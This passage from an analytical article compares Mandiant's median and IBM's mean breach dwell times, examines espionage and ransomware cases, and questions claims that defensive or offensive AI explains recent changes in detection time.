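Organisations discovered a larger share of their intrusions themselves than the 43% in 2024, and did so slightly sooner. The overall median rose because of the other cases. However, the rise from 11 to 25 days in the median for intrusions reported by outsiders is probably exaggerated. The overall median of 11 days in 2024 is hard to get from group medians of 10, 11 and 5 days, so that year's figure for outsiders may have included ransom notes.

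Mandiant attributes the longer dwell times largely to two kinds of intruder, each with a median dwell time of 122 days. Spies often work through network equipment that can't run monitoring software. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives them continued access to such equipment, lasted 393 days on average. These devices produce few logs, so AI tools that read logs are of little use on them.

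The others are North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. In several cases they kept the job for more than a year. They are also difficult for zero trust to handle, because the company issued the account and approved the access. Checking each request more carefully would limit what such an employee can reach, but it would not block one who only does the assigned work.

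### Fourteen days and 183 days

Mandiant's dwell time is comparable to IBM's 183 days to identify a breach, not to the 247 days that include containment. IBM's figure is still 13 times Mandiant's, partly because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant reports a median. A few very long breaches can raise the mean far above the median.

Suppose seven breaches go unnoticed for 1, 4, 8, 14, 90, 364 and 800 days. The median is 14 days, but the mean is 183 days (1,281 divided by 7), even though none of the breaches went unnoticed for close to 183 days.

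Mandiant's real cases are skewed in this way too. It publishes the share of cases in each range of dwell times, which allows a rough estimate of the mean. The typical values in this table are assumptions:

| Dwell time | Share of cases, 2025 | Assumed typical value | Contribution to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to a week | 41.5% | 3 days | 1.2 days |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 17 days | 3.4 days |
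| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 80 days | 21.4 days |
| 6 months to a year | 5.6% | 260 days | 14.6 days |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 700 days | 40.6 days |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 2,200 days | 4.4 days |

The contributions add up to a mean of about 86 days, and more than half of that comes from the 6% of cases that lasted over a year. Different assumptions could put the mean between about 45 and 190 days, so the choice between mean and median explains much of the gap between 14 and 183 days, but probably not all of it.

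The rest must come from differences in what the two companies count, but IBM's inclusion of accidents doesn't explain it. Mandiant investigates attacks, whereas only 55% of the breaches in IBM's 2026 survey were malicious, and human error and IT failures caused the others. In IBM's 2025 figures, accidents took less time to identify than most attacks did (167 days for a system error, 192 for phishing), so IBM's average would be even higher without them.

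The definition of a breach probably matters more. IBM counts an event only if it put thousands of records at risk. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its investigations, so its figures include many intrusions in which the attacker may have taken nothing. Some of these were presumably short because somebody caught the intruder early, and most would not qualify for IBM's survey.

IBM's averages also vary oddly little. Across nine causes of breach in the 2025 report, the average time to identify a breach ranged only from 162 days (insider error and physical theft) to 196 (supply chain compromise), though each group contained fewer than 100 organisations. If the durations were as skewed as Mandiant's, these averages would vary more, because a single three-year breach adds about 15 days to the average of a group of 60. Either IBM's sample contains few very short or very long breaches,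 or many respondents gave similar estimates. IBM's median is therefore probably much closer to its mean than in the example of seven breaches, where the median was 14 days and the mean was 183.

The sources disagree most about how long breaches go undiscovered when the attacker discloses them. Organisations that learned of a breach this way took an average of 183 days to do so in IBM's 2025 report, against a median of seven in Mandiant's cases. This gap is too large to come from comparing a mean with a median. None of Mandiant's ransomware cases lasted more than a year, and even if each had lasted as long as its reported range allows, the mean would be only about 60 days. IBM's category also includes thieves who quietly steal data and demand money later, which may account for some of the difference. But probably either the two companies are studying different kinds of incident or some of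 IBM's respondents misjudged when the breach began.

Mandiant's figures are also biased, because its clients are organisations that noticed a problem and could pay for an investigation. If an intruder has erased the early logs, the first surviving evidence may also be later than the true entry, which would make the measured dwell time too short. Fourteen days is still the better estimate for a typical targeted attack that ends in a professional investigation. IBM's figure is a useful warning of how long a thief might have an organisation's data before the organisation finds out, but it is not precise enough for planning to the nearest month.

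### When the attacker ends the dwell time

Dwell time ends when anyone notices the intruder, even if the intruder reveals itself with a ransom note. In a company that can't detect intrusions, a spy might stay for a year, but a ransomware gang that encrypts the servers on the fifth day will produce a dwell time of five days. If the company's attackers change from spies to ransomware gangs, its dwell time will fall sharply even if its defences haven't improved.

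In 2025, attackers revealed 44% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant investigated, after a median of five days. When victims discovered the intrusion themselves, the median was 12 days. Dwell time was therefore shorter at the companies that failed to detect the intrusion before the attacker revealed it. It is a poor measure of a defence unless the reader also knows who discovered or revealed the intrusion.

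This effect is small in the latest overall figure. Ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations, and without those cases the share discovered within a week would fall from 41.5% to 40.5%. The effect may have been larger in the past. Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 56 days in 2019 to 24 in 2020, and IBM dates the surge in ransomware to 2020. Detection probably improved as well, because the median for intrusions that organisations discovered themselves fell from 30 days to 12.

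Over the longer term, discovery times have fallen much more for Mandiant's clients than for the organisations in IBM's survey. Mandiant's median fell from 101 days in 2017 to 14 in 2025, while IBM's average time to identify fell from 191 days in its 2017 report to 183 in its 2026 report. Part of this difference is again due to comparing a median with a mean. But by the same rough method as before, Mandiant's mean also fell sharply, from about 160 days in 2020 to 86 in 2025. IBM's average fell only from 207 to 183 between its 2020 and 2026 reports.

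### Why both figures rose

Both measures got worse in the latest editions even though the use of defensive AI spread. In IBM's survey, the share of organisations using it extensively rose from 32% to 36%, and half of the organisations had deployed AI agents in threat hunting, response and containment.

According to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), the study's explanation is that teams with AI have generally become faster, but attackers have used AI to become more sophisticated. The law firm Baker Donelson likewise suggests in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) that complex, AI-driven attacks take longer to investigate. A year earlier, when costs and times had fallen, *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Kessem, 2025) credited "faster breach containment driven by AI-powered defenses". These explanations credit defensive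 AI when the average falls and blame attackers' AI when it rises. Either explanation could be right, but the averages alone are not evidence for either.

Between the 2024 and 2025 reports, the share of extensive AI users rose by one percentage point and the share of non-users fell by five. Applying the 2025 durations to both years' shares gives averages of about 244 days for 2024 and 242 for 2025. So even if AI caused the entire gap in duration between users and non-users, its wider use would explain only about two and a half days of that year's 17-day fall. Better tools could have contributed more, but so could many other things.

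The same reasoning applies to the latest rise, from 241 to 247 days. A four-percentage-point increase in the share of extensive AI users, each 65 days faster, would shorten the average by at most 2.6 days, which is too little to detect. If individual breaches typically differ from the average by 100 days, two random samples of 600 would often differ by six days by chance, and IBM's samples aren't random. The rise is therefore consistent with AI saving its users 65 days, with AI saving them nothing, and with no real change in the average.

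IBM's average rose to 287 days in 2021, fell to 277 in 2022, stayed there in 2023, and fell again in the next two years. This history doesn't match Baker Donelson's description of the increase as the first after five consecutive years of improvement, and it makes a small rise less surprising.

Attackers' use of AI could explain the increase only if it made breaches last much longer. IBM found that a quarter of malicious breaches involved AI, up from the 16% it reported a year earlier. For that rise of nine percentage points to add six days to the average, breaches that involved AI would have to last at least 67 days longer than the others. Victims may also find it hard to tell whether a criminal used AI to write an email or a piece of malware. Mandiant, whose investigators examine the evidence directly, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". It still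 traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

Mandiant's median has a simpler explanation for its rise, which is that more of the intruders were the kind that tries to stay hidden. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered, twice the share in 2024, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. This shift may reflect a real change in attacks or just which organisations hired Mandiant. In either case, neither the higher median nor the slightly shorter time for internal discoveries shows whether defensive AI worked.

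### Twenty-two seconds

Some attackers have become much faster. In many ransomware attacks, one group breaks in and a second carries out the extortion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median hand-off time between the two groups fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The interval is only 22 seconds because the first group now often works directly with the second and installs the second group's malware during the first infection. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes that this delivery is automated in many cases. The second group can then start work whenever it likes. Previously, the first group would break into many companies with malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, then offer the access for sale on underground markets.

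No analyst can investigate and block an intrusion in 22 seconds. The AI agents that Barbieri and colleagues tested took between 26 and 76 seconds, so they would usually be too late as well. But the damage comes after the hand-off. Mandiant's ransomware cases had a median dwell time of nine days, which suggests that a company often has days to act after the second group gets in. It can't count on having that long, though, because Mandiant's figures group together all cases of up to a week and don't show how many attacks were over within hours.

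The faster hand-off mostly changes which alerts are urgent. Suppose an employee installs a fake browser update and the security software raises a low-priority alert. In 2022, an analyst who cleaned the laptop four hours later would often have done so before anyone bought the access, but in 2025 the ransomware group would probably have had access the whole time. Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a coming hand-off, and to fix the first machine before a person starts operating inside the network.

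A team that receives tens of thousands of alerts a day can't follow this advice by hand. It could let software isolate a laptop as soon as such an alert appears and have analysts investigate afterwards, since a mistake would inconvenience only one employee. This is a better argument for automated containment than IBM's 65 days, because it depends on how the attack works and not on who chose to buy the tools. But it applies only to a limited set of attacks. Intruders got in through an earlier break-in by another group in 10% of the intrusions whose origin Mandiant could identify, and in 30% of the ransomware cases.

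Attackers are also exploiting software flaws sooner. Kutscher puts the estimated average time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically begin a week before the software's maker releases a fix. Installing updates faster can't prevent those attacks, so companies have to limit what an intruder can reach and detect the intrusion after it happens.

Fast containment doesn't help until someone detects the intruder. To counter espionage, Kutscher recommends collecting logs from network equipment and keeping them well beyond 90 days. The median dwell time in espionage cases is 122 days, so in more than half of them, a company that deletes its logs after 90 days will have lost the record of how the spy got in before it detects the intrusion.
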